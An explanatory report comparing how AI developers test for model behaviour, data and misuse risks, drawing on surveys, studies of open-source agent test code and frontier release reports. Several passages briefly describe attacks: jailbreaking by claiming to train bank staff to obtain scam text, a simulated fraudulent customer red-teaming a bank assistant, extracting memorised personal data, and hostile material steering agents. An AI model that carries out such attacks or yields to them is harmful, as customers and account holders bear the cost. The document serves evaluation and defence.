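# Why AI developers test model behaviour more than data and misuse risks

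## What counts as a behaviour, data or misuse risk, and how is each tested?

A pre-trained model is an AI model that has already been trained on a large dataset, typically for general tasks such as writing text or recognising images. Most software companies lack the expertise and computing power to train one, so they build on an existing one. Model developers are organisations that train models and release them or sell access to them. Downstream developers are people who build software on a model that another organisation trained.

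A downstream developer's work has three broad stages: choosing a model, adapting and testing it, and monitoring and maintaining it after release. Developers often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) structured interviews with 16 practitioners around these stages. They then surveyed 86 practitioners, who reported giving tests for faulty model output higher priority than tests for data problems or misuse.

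Model developers run tests too, but a downstream developer cannot assume the results apply to its own application. Even small changes to an application can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, and fine-tuning may override the model developer's safety features, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a study of how companies and researchers test general-purpose models.

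### Three kinds of risk

Gao and colleagues asked practitioners what "AI safety" meant in their own projects, rather than starting from a ready-made list of risks. They collected the concrete failures that people described and sorted them into three groups: data, model behaviour, and "misuse and exploitation".

Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer customers' questions and handle small jobs such as replacing a lost card. The bank buys access to another company's model, fine-tunes it on several years of support conversations, and connects it to the bank's policy documents and account records.

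Data risks come from the content of training or fine-tuning data, or from how people store, access and move it. The bank's old conversations contain names, addresses and account numbers. They probably also contain some curt or prejudiced replies from human staff, which the model could learn to copy. A developer who takes the conversations home on a laptop creates a data risk before any training. The model developer's original training data, which the bank may be unable to inspect, also creates a data risk.

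Behaviour risk is the risk that a model's output is wrong, unreliable, biased or harmful in ordinary use, even if nobody intends harm. For example, an assistant might quote last year's overdraft fee, invent a refund policy, insult a customer, or give worse help to people who write in imperfect English.

Misuse risk is the risk that people use a system maliciously or outside its intended purpose. For example, a fraudster might ask the assistant to draft a convincing scam message. Gao and colleagues also include over-reliance and unintended use in this category, so a well-meaning customer who settles a tax question on the assistant's word alone counts as misusing it.

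### One test for each

A test, or evaluation, is a procedure that produces evidence about how a system performs or fails. The bank could set up a test for each risk as follows.

| Risk | Input | Pass criterion | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: wrong or offensive answers | Conversations with a simulated customer, for example one who has lost a wallet | The account records end up correct, the customer hears the right facts, and no reply breaks a written rule on offensive language | The bank, or an outside tester with access to the assistant; the model developer can test the underlying model only |
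| Data: personal records in the fine-tuning data | The support conversations, after staff have masked personal details and before training | Neither an automated search nor a human reading of a random sample turns up a real name, address or account number | The bank, or a contractor whom the bank allows to see the conversations |
| Misuse: fraud advice | Requests for help with a scam, some plain and some disguised | No reply enables, encourages or endorses the fraud | The bank, the model developer or an outside tester |

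*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to the behaviour test. It simulates a bank with 698 policy documents and 97 customer-support tasks, in which one language model plays the customer and another plays the assistant. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the assistant to freeze a card, but the card's policy and the transaction history require the assistant to cancel it. The assistant passes a task if the bank's database ends in the correct state. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (since superseded), passed about 26% of the tasks on a single attempt. No model passed more than about 13% when it had to succeed on all four attempts.

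*Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses the same tasks, describes the pass check as a comparison of database records, which a program can do without a human or AI judge in all but one task. Under the rule in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the assistant must also tell the customer every required fact. With a records-only rule, an assistant that cancelled the right card but misquoted the replacement fee would pass. Offensive language needs a different kind of scoring, because there is no single correct answer to compare a reply with. The bank would therefore need both of the methods that Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, which are scoring against an objective reference and scoring against a rubric, a written set of criteria that a person or another model applies.

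The data test differs from the other two because nobody talks to the assistant. Some definitions of evaluation would exclude it. Burden and colleagues, for example, define AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behavioural properties of AI systems and their effects on society, and searching a file of old conversations measures no behaviour. But the search does produce evidence about whether the bank's masking step worked, which the bank needs to know before it trains anything.

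The table's pass criterion for fraud advice comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium, lists scams and fraud among its hazards and fails any response that enables, encourages or endorses the crime. A response that only describes a crime does not fail, so the assistant may still explain to a worried customer how a common scam works. Its successor, *AILuminate* (2025), tests general-purpose chatbots with prompts meant to draw out dangerous or illegal help across 12 categories of hazard.

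A bank assistant that can take actions can do more damage than one that only gives advice. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) takes the simulated bank from *τ-Knowledge* and replaces the honest customer with a fraudulent one. It is a benchmark version of red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. A judge reads the whole conversation and passes the assistant only if it meets every requirement for that scenario. Refusing is often not enough, because the assistant may also have to recognise the warning sign and transfer the case to a human with the correct reason. Earlier events also matter, so a correct recovery code is normally acceptable, but not when the caller gives it straight after a near-miss guess. In a preliminary test, four assistants handled between 49% and 65% of 107 attacks safely, but one run per scenario is weak evidence for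 ranking models. The design is more instructive than the scores, because the same bank and much the same software can test either behaviour or misuse, depending on what the simulated customer wants.

### Where the categories overlap

A single event can involve behaviour, data and misuse risks. Suppose someone types the opening of a stranger's old complaint and the assistant completes it with the stranger's account number. Gao and colleagues class leakage from the model as a behaviour risk because it appears in a reply. But the cause is in the data, where the masking step missed the number. If the person typed the opening to see what would come out, the event is also malicious use, which Gao and colleagues say includes attempts to steal training data.

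Researchers can test for such leaks directly. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) defines three forms of memorisation, two of which apply to the bank's case. In verbatim memorisation, the model reproduces a personal detail when the tester supplies the text that came immediately before it in the training data. In associative memorisation, the tester supplies related information instead, such as the owner's name. The usual criterion is strict. The model is set to pick the most probable next piece of text at every step, and a leak counts only if the entire detail appears unbroken in the output. The tester needs the original conversations to supply the preceding text, so the bank can run the verbatim test but most outsiders cannot.

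Passing that test gives limited reassurance. In one comparison in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a stronger extraction method recovered more than ten times as many distinct personal details as the plain opening text did. Results from the simpler method are therefore a lower bound on what a model has memorised. In the same experiments, fine-tuning increased leakage on one synthetic dataset but reduced total leakage on a small set of pathology records, and the bank could not assume that its own case resembled either. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) examines the situation closest to the bank's, in which an attacker tries to recover details about a person from a model that an organisation has fine-tuned on a small private dataset. Its test domains are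 medicine and law.

The other hard case is the user who provokes a harmful answer. If a customer asks about a suspicious text message and the assistant writes a polished version of the scam, that is a behaviour failure. It is misuse when a fraudster gets the same text by claiming to train bank staff. Practitioners call this jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get round a model's restrictions. The two replies may be identical, and the only difference is the user's purpose, which a conversation log does not record.

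Gao and colleagues had the same difficulty when they labelled 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from deployed AI. They let an incident have more than one label, and 15.1% of the incidents involved both an unreliable model and irresponsible or unintended use.

These overlaps affect any count of tests. One researcher can count a jailbreak test as a behaviour test and another as a misuse test, and a leak test could go under any of the three headings. The error is likely to inflate the number of behaviour tests, because bad data and malicious users often do their damage through the model's outputs. A researcher who sorts tests by what they examine, rather than by what caused the problem, will tend to count more of them as behaviour tests.

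### Tests, safeguards and monitoring

One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on a banking application, masked customers' sensitive details before training. Masking is a safeguard because it prevents or limits harm whether or not anyone checks it. Searching for details that the masking missed is a test. If the bank's staff keep checking samples of live conversations for exposed account numbers after release, they are monitoring.

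Gao and colleagues asked survey respondents separately about testing models, ensuring dataset quality and following security practices. They left out filtering and monitoring of inputs and outputs because fewer than half of the interviewees had mentioned either. Because the questions were separate, a developer who spends weeks cleaning support conversations would most naturally report that work under dataset quality, and could truthfully give a low rating to *testing* for data risks.

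An untested safeguard may offer little protection. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, mostly from Bloomberg, listed content risks specific to finance and tested existing open-source guardrails (filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs) on red-teaming data. The guardrails failed to detect most of those risks. A bank that had installed one and done nothing more would have had little protection, even though its documentation listed a safeguard.

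The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees reported that test results do not always change what a company does or whether it releases a model. The Institute concluded that incident reporting and monitoring after release are needed alongside tests, partly because good results in a laboratory do not guarantee the same behaviour in real conditions.

Software projects often have a safeguard but no matching test. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined the code and documentation of 157 open-source AI agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as editing files or browsing the web. Of these agents, 148 could run commands on the host computer, and 137 of those had some control that requires approval or authorisation. Only 8 of the 157 projects had tests for jailbreaks, hidden instructions in material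 the agent reads, or similar attacks.

### Three measures of attention

The most direct measure of how much attention a risk gets would be the hours and money an organisation spends on it. Researchers have mostly had to rely instead on the priority developers say they give it, the tests in their code, and published results.

Survey answers, tests in the code and published results can all fail to show where a developer spent most of its money. Suppose the bank spends most of its money on data, paying a contractor for six months to clean the support conversations, while one engineer spends an afternoon generating four hundred short behaviour tests with questions about fees. In a survey, the engineer calls both jobs critical. The code contains the four hundred behaviour tests and no data tests, and the bank publishes a single figure for accuracy.

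Gao and colleagues measured reported priority on a four-point scale from "I don't do this at all" to "I prioritise this as a critical task". The scale mixes how often people do something with how important they think it is, and neither measures how much work they do. In the interviews, some developers tested a model by trying a few random questions, while others combined automated scoring with human review, and both groups could choose the top of the scale. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the practices are self-reported, so respondents may have described what they believe they ought to do.

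Dai and colleagues counted tests in code, so their results don't rely on people's memory or good intentions. They found conventional software tests in 87.3% of the projects. But they recorded only whether a kind of test was present, so a project with one such test counts the same as a project with a thousand. Manual testing may also leave no trace in the code. The results depend heavily on how tests are labelled, too. Only 5.1% of projects had tests for attacks such as jailbreaks, while 60.5% had security or safety tests of any kind. Researchers can't use this method on private companies' code.

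*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses published results to map the coverage of first-party evaluations, which a model's own developer carries out, and third-party evaluations, which outside bodies carry out. Companies choose which results to publish and, as the Ada Lovelace Institute notes, can also choose which evaluations to run. A company may have good reason to keep a fraud test private, since a detailed report of which tricks worked would help fraudsters. Published results can therefore understate how much testing a company does. They can also overstate it, because a university team can publish a long study of a company's model without the company spending anything on the research.

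## How large is the gap among developers who build on other companies' models?

In a survey by Gao and colleagues, downstream developers rated testing for behaviour risks about a quarter of a point higher on a four-point scale than testing for data or misuse risks. The gap is modest, because average scores for all three kinds of testing were close to 3. The divide is different in studies of test code from open-source projects, where tests of ordinary correctness are common and tests for bias or deliberate attacks are rare.

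### Who answered the survey

Gao and colleagues found most of their interviewees through Hugging Face, a website where people share and download models. They wrote to 667 users who had paid accounts or belonged to larger company and non-profit accounts, and 13 gave interviews. They found another five interviewees through their own contacts. The current version of the paper analyses 16 of these 18 interviews.

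The researchers then turned the recurring answers into 43 survey statements. Respondents rated the importance of eight concerns, rated eight practices separately for data, behaviour and misuse risks, and said how much they agreed that each of eleven problems made the work difficult. The survey took about 15 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds per statement, so the scores are quick judgements.

Gao and colleagues recruited 128 IT workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They removed 27 who lacked relevant experience and 15 because of how they described a recent AI project, which left 86 respondents.

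About half of the 86 respondents had built only one to five pieces of software on pre-trained models, and 47% had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, the technique behind most current AI models. The interviewees generally had more experience. Gao and colleagues also had to trust what respondents said about their jobs, although two of the researchers separately checked each project description for authenticity. The sample is reasonable for a first study, but its percentages can't be taken as shares of all downstream developers.

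### The scores

For each kind of risk, respondents said how much priority they gave to testing, from 1 (none) to 4 (critical).

| Risk | Average priority of testing | Gap from behaviour | p-value | Cohen's d | Gave testing low priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 3.22 | – | – | – | 16% (about 14 people) |
| Data | 2.95 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.40 | 23% (about 20 people) |
| Misuse | 2.94 | 0.28 | 0.004 | 0.41 | 27% (about 23 people) |

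The numbers of people are approximate, because respondents could also answer "I do not know" or "Does not apply".

Across 86 people, a gap of 0.27 points adds up to about 23 steps on the scale. The averages would differ by that much if 23 people rated behaviour one step above data and everyone else rated the two equally, or if 40 people rated behaviour one step higher, 17 rated it one step lower and the rest rated the two equally. The averages alone cannot rule out the second case, in which a fair number of developers would have the opposite priorities from the average.

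In the low-priority column, about six more people gave low priority to testing for data risks than to testing for behaviour risks, and about nine more gave low priority to testing for misuse than to testing for behaviour risks. If "low priority" covers the two lowest answers, a net shift of six people into that category accounts for only about six of the 23 steps. Most of the rest probably comes from people who called behaviour tests critical and data tests regular. The typical difference would then be between urgent and routine work, and only a handful of respondents would be testing behaviour while neglecting data and misuse.

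### Could chance explain the gap?

Every respondent rated all three risks, so Gao and colleagues could compare each person's own ratings. This keeps the results from being skewed by people who give everything high ratings.

The comparison of behaviour with data uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which subtracts each person's data rating from their behaviour rating. It drops anyone who gave the same rating twice, ranks the remaining differences by size, and adds up the ranks separately for people who favoured behaviour and people who favoured data. If developers treated the two risks alike, the totals should be similar. The p-value of 0.007 means that a split at least this uneven would occur about seven times in 1,000 if there were no real difference.

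The researchers also calculated Cohen's d, because a p-value does not measure how big a difference is. Cohen's d divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Here the gap is 0.27 points and d is 0.40, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.68 points. Gao and colleagues call the effect moderate, which is fair but a little generous, since the usual rule of thumb treats a d of 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium.

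The gap is plausibly between a little under 0.1 points and a little under 0.5, based on a rough calculation that treats the p-values as if they came from an ordinary comparison of averages. A gap at the low end would hardly matter in practice.

There is also the problem of multiple comparisons. Eight practices and three pairs of risks make 24 possible comparisons, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, about one in 20 will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. Whether the testing result survives depends on which comparisons go into the count:

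- If the correction covers the three pairs of risks within a single practice, the threshold is about 0.0167, and both testing gaps pass.
- If it covers all 24 comparisons, the threshold falls to about 0.002, and neither testing gap passes.

Comparing the paper's first and current versions suggests that the narrower count is correct. Gao and colleagues posted the first version in March 2025 as *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. It reported that developers gave significantly more priority to documenting behaviour risks than data risks (p = 0.017). The current version gives the same documentation scores but no longer calls the difference significant, which fits a significance threshold of 0.0167. The p-values for testing are the same in both versions, and the first version describes no correction, so they are probably uncorrected.

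A Bonferroni correction for all 24 comparisons would probably be too strict, because the comparisons reuse the same people and many of the same ratings. The text of the first version also reports five significant differences, and behaviour scores higher in all five, which would be unlikely by chance alone. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that respondents leaned towards behaviour, but not that the gap was exactly a quarter of a point.

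### Two related practices

Developers also focus more on behaviour risks in what Gao and colleagues call iterative refinement, which means adjusting a model or its surroundings, checking the result and trying again. The average was 3.24 for behaviour risks, 3.00 for data risks and 2.98 for misuse risks. The gap between behaviour and misuse has a p-value of 0.004 and an effect size of 0.33. The gap between behaviour and data has a p-value of 0.017, which narrowly misses the corrected threshold for significance.

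The interviews suggest why the two practices go together. One developer rewrote a model's prompt, the standing instructions it receives, to keep the model polite. Another fine-tuned a speech-recognition model on more varied accents because it performed badly for rural speakers. In both cases the developer noticed a fault in the output and tried to correct it. Developers who test behaviour more will find more such faults and spend more time fixing them. The refinement scores may therefore largely reflect the testing scores, which makes them weak as independent confirmation.

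The answers about building evaluation datasets, the collections of examples that developers use for testing, don't fit this gap so well. For each risk, between 73% and 76% of respondents called this a regular or priority task. If developers gave misuse tests distinctly less attention, they would probably also spend less effort preparing misuse examples. They might prepare examples for every risk but run the behaviour tests more eagerly, or they might rely on quick manual checks of behaviour that need no dataset. A gap of a quarter of a point may also be close to the smallest that a 15-minute survey can detect.

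### Developers rate data risks as highly important

Gao and colleagues asked how important it was to check for each of eight concerns, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings don't support the idea that developers test less for data and misuse risks simply because they care less about them.

| Risk | Concern | Average importance | Rated it very or extremely important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Content of the fine-tuning data | 4.56 | 97% |
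| Data | Content of the pre-training data | 4.52 | 96% |
| Data | Storage, access and transfer | 4.35 | 84% |
| Behaviour | Leakage of private data from the model | 4.55 | 87% |
| Behaviour | Unreliable output | 4.27 | 87% |
| Behaviour | Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 78% |
| Misuse | Malicious use | 4.35 | 87% |
| Misuse | Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 81% |

Respondents rated fine-tuning data highest, and nearly all of them called it very or extremely important. Unreliable output and harmful output, the behaviour risks most people would think of first, came near the bottom. Malicious use scored slightly higher than either. Only irresponsible or unintended use, such as relying too heavily on a model's answers, had both a low rating and a low priority in testing.

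The exact order does not deserve much weight. Every average is above 4.2, so respondents thought everything on the list was important, and the importance scale differs from the testing scale in length and wording. Still, the people who put data at the top for importance gave data tests less priority than behaviour tests. They may have handled data another way, since "ensure dataset quality" had the highest average score of any practice in the survey, at 3.25.

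### What the question measured

Gao and colleagues write that developers test for behaviour risks "significantly more frequently". Their scale doesn't support that wording, because its top answer is about priority, not frequency. Suppose the bank's software automatically scans every new batch of support conversations for account numbers. The engineer who set up the scan may hardly think about it and call it a regular task, but call a single review of the assistant's answers before launch critical. The review would then score higher even though the scan happens far more often.

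A bigger problem is that the table counts leakage as a behaviour risk. An engineer who spends a week trying to make the assistant reveal account numbers would report that week as behaviour testing, although many people would call it a test for a data risk. Leakage was the second most important concern in the survey, so tests for it may be a substantial part of the testing that developers had in mind. The survey asked about practices for each broad category of risk, not for each concern, so nobody can recalculate the gap with leakage counted as a data risk. If they could, the gap between behaviour and data might shrink or disappear. The gap between behaviour and misuse would be less affected, but it would also become less certain.

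The wording of the statement could push answers in the same direction. The first version of the paper calls the practice "test and evaluate AI model safety", and the current version replaces "safety" with "failures" but reports the same scores. Both phrases mention the model, so if respondents saw something similar, someone who searches a dataset for phone numbers may not have counted that as testing a model.

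Respondents may also have exaggerated, but this could create the gap only if they exaggerated more about behaviour than about data and misuse. If everyone inflated all three answers by half a point, the differences between the averages would stay the same. A bias towards behaviour would need a more specific cause, such as developers thinking that a competent colleague would check a model's answers.

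The answers are also old for this field, since respondents completed the survey before the paper's first version appeared in March 2025. Gao and colleagues did not study agents, and they say their findings may not apply to safety-critical systems, where regulation is usually stricter. An agent that can read untrusted web pages and run commands gives attackers an opening that a simple chatbot does not. Developers of such agents may give misuse tests more priority than these respondents did, but no repeat of the survey has shown whether they do.

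### Difficulties that apply to every risk

The survey also asked what made the work difficult, and several of the answers look like obvious explanations for the gap. Some 85% of respondents agreed that missing benchmarks and evaluation methods were a problem, and the same share said this of missing monitoring systems. Agreement was 86% for gaps in technical knowledge, 83% for staff shortages, and 74% for lack of money and time. Staff shortages and poor documentation tied for the highest average score, 4.26 out of 5.

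In the interviews, one developer complained, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." Another said that public benchmarks often did not match the tasks and subject areas of a real project. A third had to build evaluation data from scratch and found its quality hard to control.

These difficulties don't explain why behaviour tests have higher priority, because Gao and colleagues asked about each difficulty once, not separately for each risk. A bank with too few engineers will do less testing of every kind. Staff shortages can explain the gap only if misuse tests need more staff than behaviour tests, or if managers cut misuse tests first. Similarly, a respondent who agreed that benchmarks were missing might have meant benchmarks for fraud, personal data or the quality of answers in Welsh.

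Gao and colleagues say that the survey responses are in a public GitHub repository. A researcher could use the individual answers to count how many people rated behaviour above, below or equal to data, and to check whether those who complained about missing benchmarks also had the widest gaps. Such a link would not prove that missing benchmarks caused the gap, but finding no link would be evidence against that explanation.

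### Tests in older machine-learning projects

In an early study of test code, *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2024) examined the tests in 11 open-source machine-learning projects by hand. The projects ranged from autonomous driving and voice recognition to recommendation systems and medical software. They identified 17 properties that the tests checked, such as correctness, efficiency and fairness.

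Developers concentrated on a few of these properties, including consistency, correctness and efficiency. Tests for security and privacy made up 2% in computer-vision projects, 0.9% in application platforms and 0.5% in language projects. Tests for bias and fairness made up 6% in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision.

These figures are old and describe a different kind of work. Openja and colleagues followed a process in which engineers collect data and train a model, whereas downstream developers start with a model that someone else has trained. The fairness figures still help in interpreting the survey, because biased output is a behaviour risk that developers rarely tested for. The behaviour they tested well was whether the software gave correct and consistent results.

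Counting every test that involves data would overstate how much developers test for data risks. Much of the testing in the study took place during model training and feature engineering, the stage at which engineers prepare data for the model. Checks at that stage include whether the data has the expected fields and whether each field holds the expected type of value. The bank's conversations could pass such a check with every customer's account number still in them.

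### Tests in recent agent projects

Dai and colleagues examined 157 agent projects in 2026. All of them connect to a language model, which makes them much closer to downstream development, though the sample includes a few products from model developers, such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

Most of the projects had conventional software tests. Dai and colleagues also looked for evaluations, benchmarks and red-teaming material, which examine what an agent chooses to do, and found some in 78 projects (49.7%). Security or safety tests were more common, at 60.5%. This appears to reverse the order in the survey, where behaviour came first.

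The tests themselves make that reading doubtful. One project in the sample, Browser Use, lets a model operate a web browser. Its security tests check that the agent cannot open a blocked website, that the software's copy of a page omits password fields, and that sensitive values do not appear in results. The password test concerns how data moves, so it could count as a data-risk test. The blocked-website test could belong to behaviour or misuse, because the block works the same way whether the model has made a mistake or an attacker has tricked it. Dai and colleagues did not sort tests into the survey's three categories, and many would not fit into just one.

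Few projects test for deliberate attacks, however the results are sorted. Dai and colleagues identified 45 projects in which untrusted material, such as a web page or a file, could influence the agent's later actions. Only eight projects in the whole sample tested for such attacks, so at least 37 of the 45 had no visible test for them.

The agent projects also don't match the survey. Only 16% of respondents gave behaviour tests low priority, yet about half of the projects had no visible evaluation of what the agent chooses to do. This may partly be because survey respondents and open-source agent developers are different groups, and because trying a few prompts by hand leaves nothing in the code. Some respondents may also have been thinking of conventional software tests when they said they tested a model's behaviour.

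### How thorough the tests are

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how thorough the existing tests were in ten popular agent systems. They studied the harness, the software around the model that passes it information, carries out its requests and enforces limits. They focused particularly on the parts that depend on the model's output, such as the code that reads a model's request to delete a file and decides whether to allow it.

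On average, existing tests ran 44% of the lines in those parts and 41% of the branches, which are the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. A test can run a line without detecting a fault in it, so the researchers also inserted small faults and counted how many made a test fail. The tests caught 33.6% of these faults.

Projects varied widely around these averages. Tests ran about 5% of the lines that depend on model output in RD-Agent, a system for automating data-driven research, and about 93% in Kimi Code, a programming assistant. A project can have the right kinds of test and still leave most of this code unchecked. Browser Use had 869 tests, including the sensible security tests described above, but they ran only 28% of the lines that depend on model output and caught a quarter of the inserted faults.

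Xiong and colleagues found that tests covered 41% of the branches in code that depends on the model, compared with 37% across the projects as a whole. They conclude that model-dependent code receives too little attention. The figures support the claim that testing is thin, but developers do not seem to neglect this code more than the rest. Within it, the checks that control whether an agent may use a tool or take an action generally had better coverage than the code that coordinates the agent's work. That is mildly encouraging for preventing misuse, because those checks are among the barriers an attacker has to get past.

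The missing tests left bugs undetected. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that writes tests for this kind of code, and it found 122 bugs in the systems they studied. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the researchers submitted the paper.

### Is the tested behaviour mostly ordinary correctness?

In open-source code, developers mostly test the software around a model rather than the model's behaviour. The conventional tests that Dai and colleagues found mostly check things like whether the software saves a setting or reads a tool's input correctly. The harness tests that Xiong and colleagues measured check whether software responds properly to what a model produces. A bank's software could pass both kinds of test even if its assistant insulted customers.

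Evaluations of the model's own choices also tend to focus on whether it can do its job. Gemini CLI's evaluations, for example, check whether the agent picks the expected tools, delegates subtasks properly and uses its memory. Alibaba's DeepResearch agent includes data and scripts for evaluating web search. One exception is Cordum, whose red-team scenarios test its approval rules and the separation between its customers.

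The developers Gao and colleagues interviewed had a broader range of concerns. One tested correctness by comparing a model's answers with real customer-support conversations to find invented facts. Another collected test material on sensitive topics, and a third rewrote question-and-answer pairs that assumed American culture so that they reflected other traditions. Some used a second language model to judge whether answers were biased or harmful. The survey used a single rating for all of this behaviour testing, so a developer who checks only for wrong overdraft fees and one who also checks for racist replies could both have answered 4.

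## Do the companies that train frontier models show the same pattern?

Companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, share only part of the pattern that Gao and colleagues found in their survey of downstream developers. Their release reports cover harmful and biased output much more often than privacy, which fits the survey. But several of the largest companies have also published tests of whether a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, so misuse is not clearly the risk they test least.

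Nearly all of this evidence comes from published results, which leave out any test that a company kept private.

### Behaviour and privacy in release reports

Reuel and colleagues gathered the material that more than 50 organisations published when they released models, including technical reports, blog posts and system cards, which describe a developer's tests and safeguards. They counted everything from one launch as a single report, for a total of 186 reports in the version of their paper published at the ICML conference in 2026. They searched between July and October 2025, so the results do not cover newer models.

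They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact. Suppose the bank wants to know whether a model repeats personal details from its training data. A report with only a promise to respect privacy scores 0, because it mentions no evaluation. It scores 1 if the company states that it checks for leaks of personal data, 2 if the report includes a leak rate on a named benchmark, and 3 if it also properly explains how the company measured that rate.

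| Kind of impact | Closest risk | Release reports with nothing on it | Average score in release reports | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | Behaviour | 50.0% | 0.91 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | Behaviour | 65.1% | 0.72 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | Behaviour | 67.2% | 0.70 | 465 |
| Privacy and data protection | Data, with overlaps | 82.8% | 0.28 | 162 |
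| Energy use and emissions | None | 58.6% | 0.66 | 154 |
| Financial cost | None | 53.8% | 0.54 | 164 |
| Conditions of data and moderation workers | None | 91.9% | 0.12 | 0 |

The average scores combine the quarterly averages that Reuel and colleagues publish, weighted by the number of releases in each quarter.

Of the four impacts that correspond to a behaviour or data risk, privacy has by far the lowest score. Companies mentioned evaluating it in only 32 of the 186 reports, compared with 93 for sensitive content. They also gave less detail when they mentioned it. Counting only the reports that addressed each impact, the average score is about 1.6 for privacy, 1.8 for sensitive content and 2.1 for bias.

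However, privacy is an imperfect measure of data risk. Reuel and colleagues use the term mainly for models that memorise or leak protected information, which Gao and colleagues class as a behaviour risk. Counting privacy as a behaviour risk would leave Reuel and colleagues' study with almost no measure of data testing, because its only other data-related item concerns workers' pay and conditions. The study would then have no obvious category for crediting a company that searched its training data for account numbers before training.

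The average also covers many organisations that do not train frontier models, such as universities and small image-generation companies, so the scores for individual companies are more relevant here.

| Company | Release reports | Sensitive content | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.11 |
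| OpenAI | 17 | 1.29 | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Alibaba | 10 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every company in the table scored lower on privacy than on sensitive content, except xAI, which scored zero on all seven impacts. Anthropic's privacy score of 0.11 comes from one vague mention of a privacy evaluation in nine reports. Google scored much higher, so a large company under commercial pressure can publish privacy results.

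Several companies have become less informative over time. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its early language models, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Reporting across the field has not declined steadily. None of the 22 releases in the second quarter of 2025 mentioned a privacy evaluation, but the 11 releases in the third quarter averaged 0.64 on privacy, well above the long-run average. With so few releases in each quarter, one or two thorough reports can change the average substantially.

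### What a score of zero means

A zero means that the company published nothing about an evaluation at launch, though it may still have run one. Under the scoring rules, a report that admitted to skipping a test would also have scored zero, but Reuel and colleagues found no report that did so. Readers therefore cannot tell from the reports which tests companies kept private and which they never ran.

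Companies publish some results only after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results for it about a year and a half later. A bank that chose GPT-3.5 in the meantime would have had to run its own fairness tests or go without. Reuel and colleagues found far fewer reports published after release than at launch, but the later ones tended to be more thorough.

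The researchers scored how well a company described an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was, so a careful description of a poor leak test could earn a 3. A company that had an excellent test but kept it private would get a 0.

The scoring seems reasonably reliable. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did it, and a second person independently scored 390 items. The two scores matched exactly for 85% of these and were within one point for 96%. Disagreement between scorers is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between privacy and sensitive content.

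### Outside testers also concentrate on behaviour

Reuel and colleagues also collected 248 sources published after release, mostly academic papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models by test score). Their paper's summary calls these third-party sources, but 17 came entirely from model developers and another 20 from developers who tested their own models alongside competitors'. The remaining 211 were fully independent.

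The independent evaluations averaged 2.64 out of 3 for detail, compared with 0.77 for everything companies published about their own models, including later reports. This comparison is unfair to the companies because the researchers scored every release report, whatever it contained, but found outside evaluations by searching for work on each topic. A release report that ignores privacy therefore lowers the companies' privacy average, while an academic paper that ignores privacy isn't counted in the outsiders' average.

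The gap shrinks if the comparison leaves out release reports that don't mention an evaluation. The release reports that mentioned a bias evaluation averaged about 2.1, against roughly 2.9 for outside evaluations of bias. For privacy, the figures are about 1.6 and 2.5. The outside figures are estimates from the paper's overall averages and could be off by a few tenths. Outside evaluators still explain their work better, but the companies' main shortcoming is that most of their reports don't mention these evaluations at all.

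About half of the outside evaluations concerned sensitive content, and only 6% concerned privacy. The researchers found 101 outside evaluations of sensitive content and 6 of privacy for Anthropic's models, and 127 and 12 for Google's. University researchers have no product to protect, so a company's wish to hide bad privacy results can't fully explain why there are so few privacy tests.

These counts exaggerate the difference somewhat. Reuel and colleagues count each tested model separately, so a leaderboard that ranks 30 models for toxic language adds 30 evaluations. They also used five search terms for sensitive content, including the very broad word "harm", but only "privacy", "copyright" and "data protection" for privacy. Even so, a ratio of more than eight to one is too large to attribute confidently to search terms.

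### Most tests in system cards are internal

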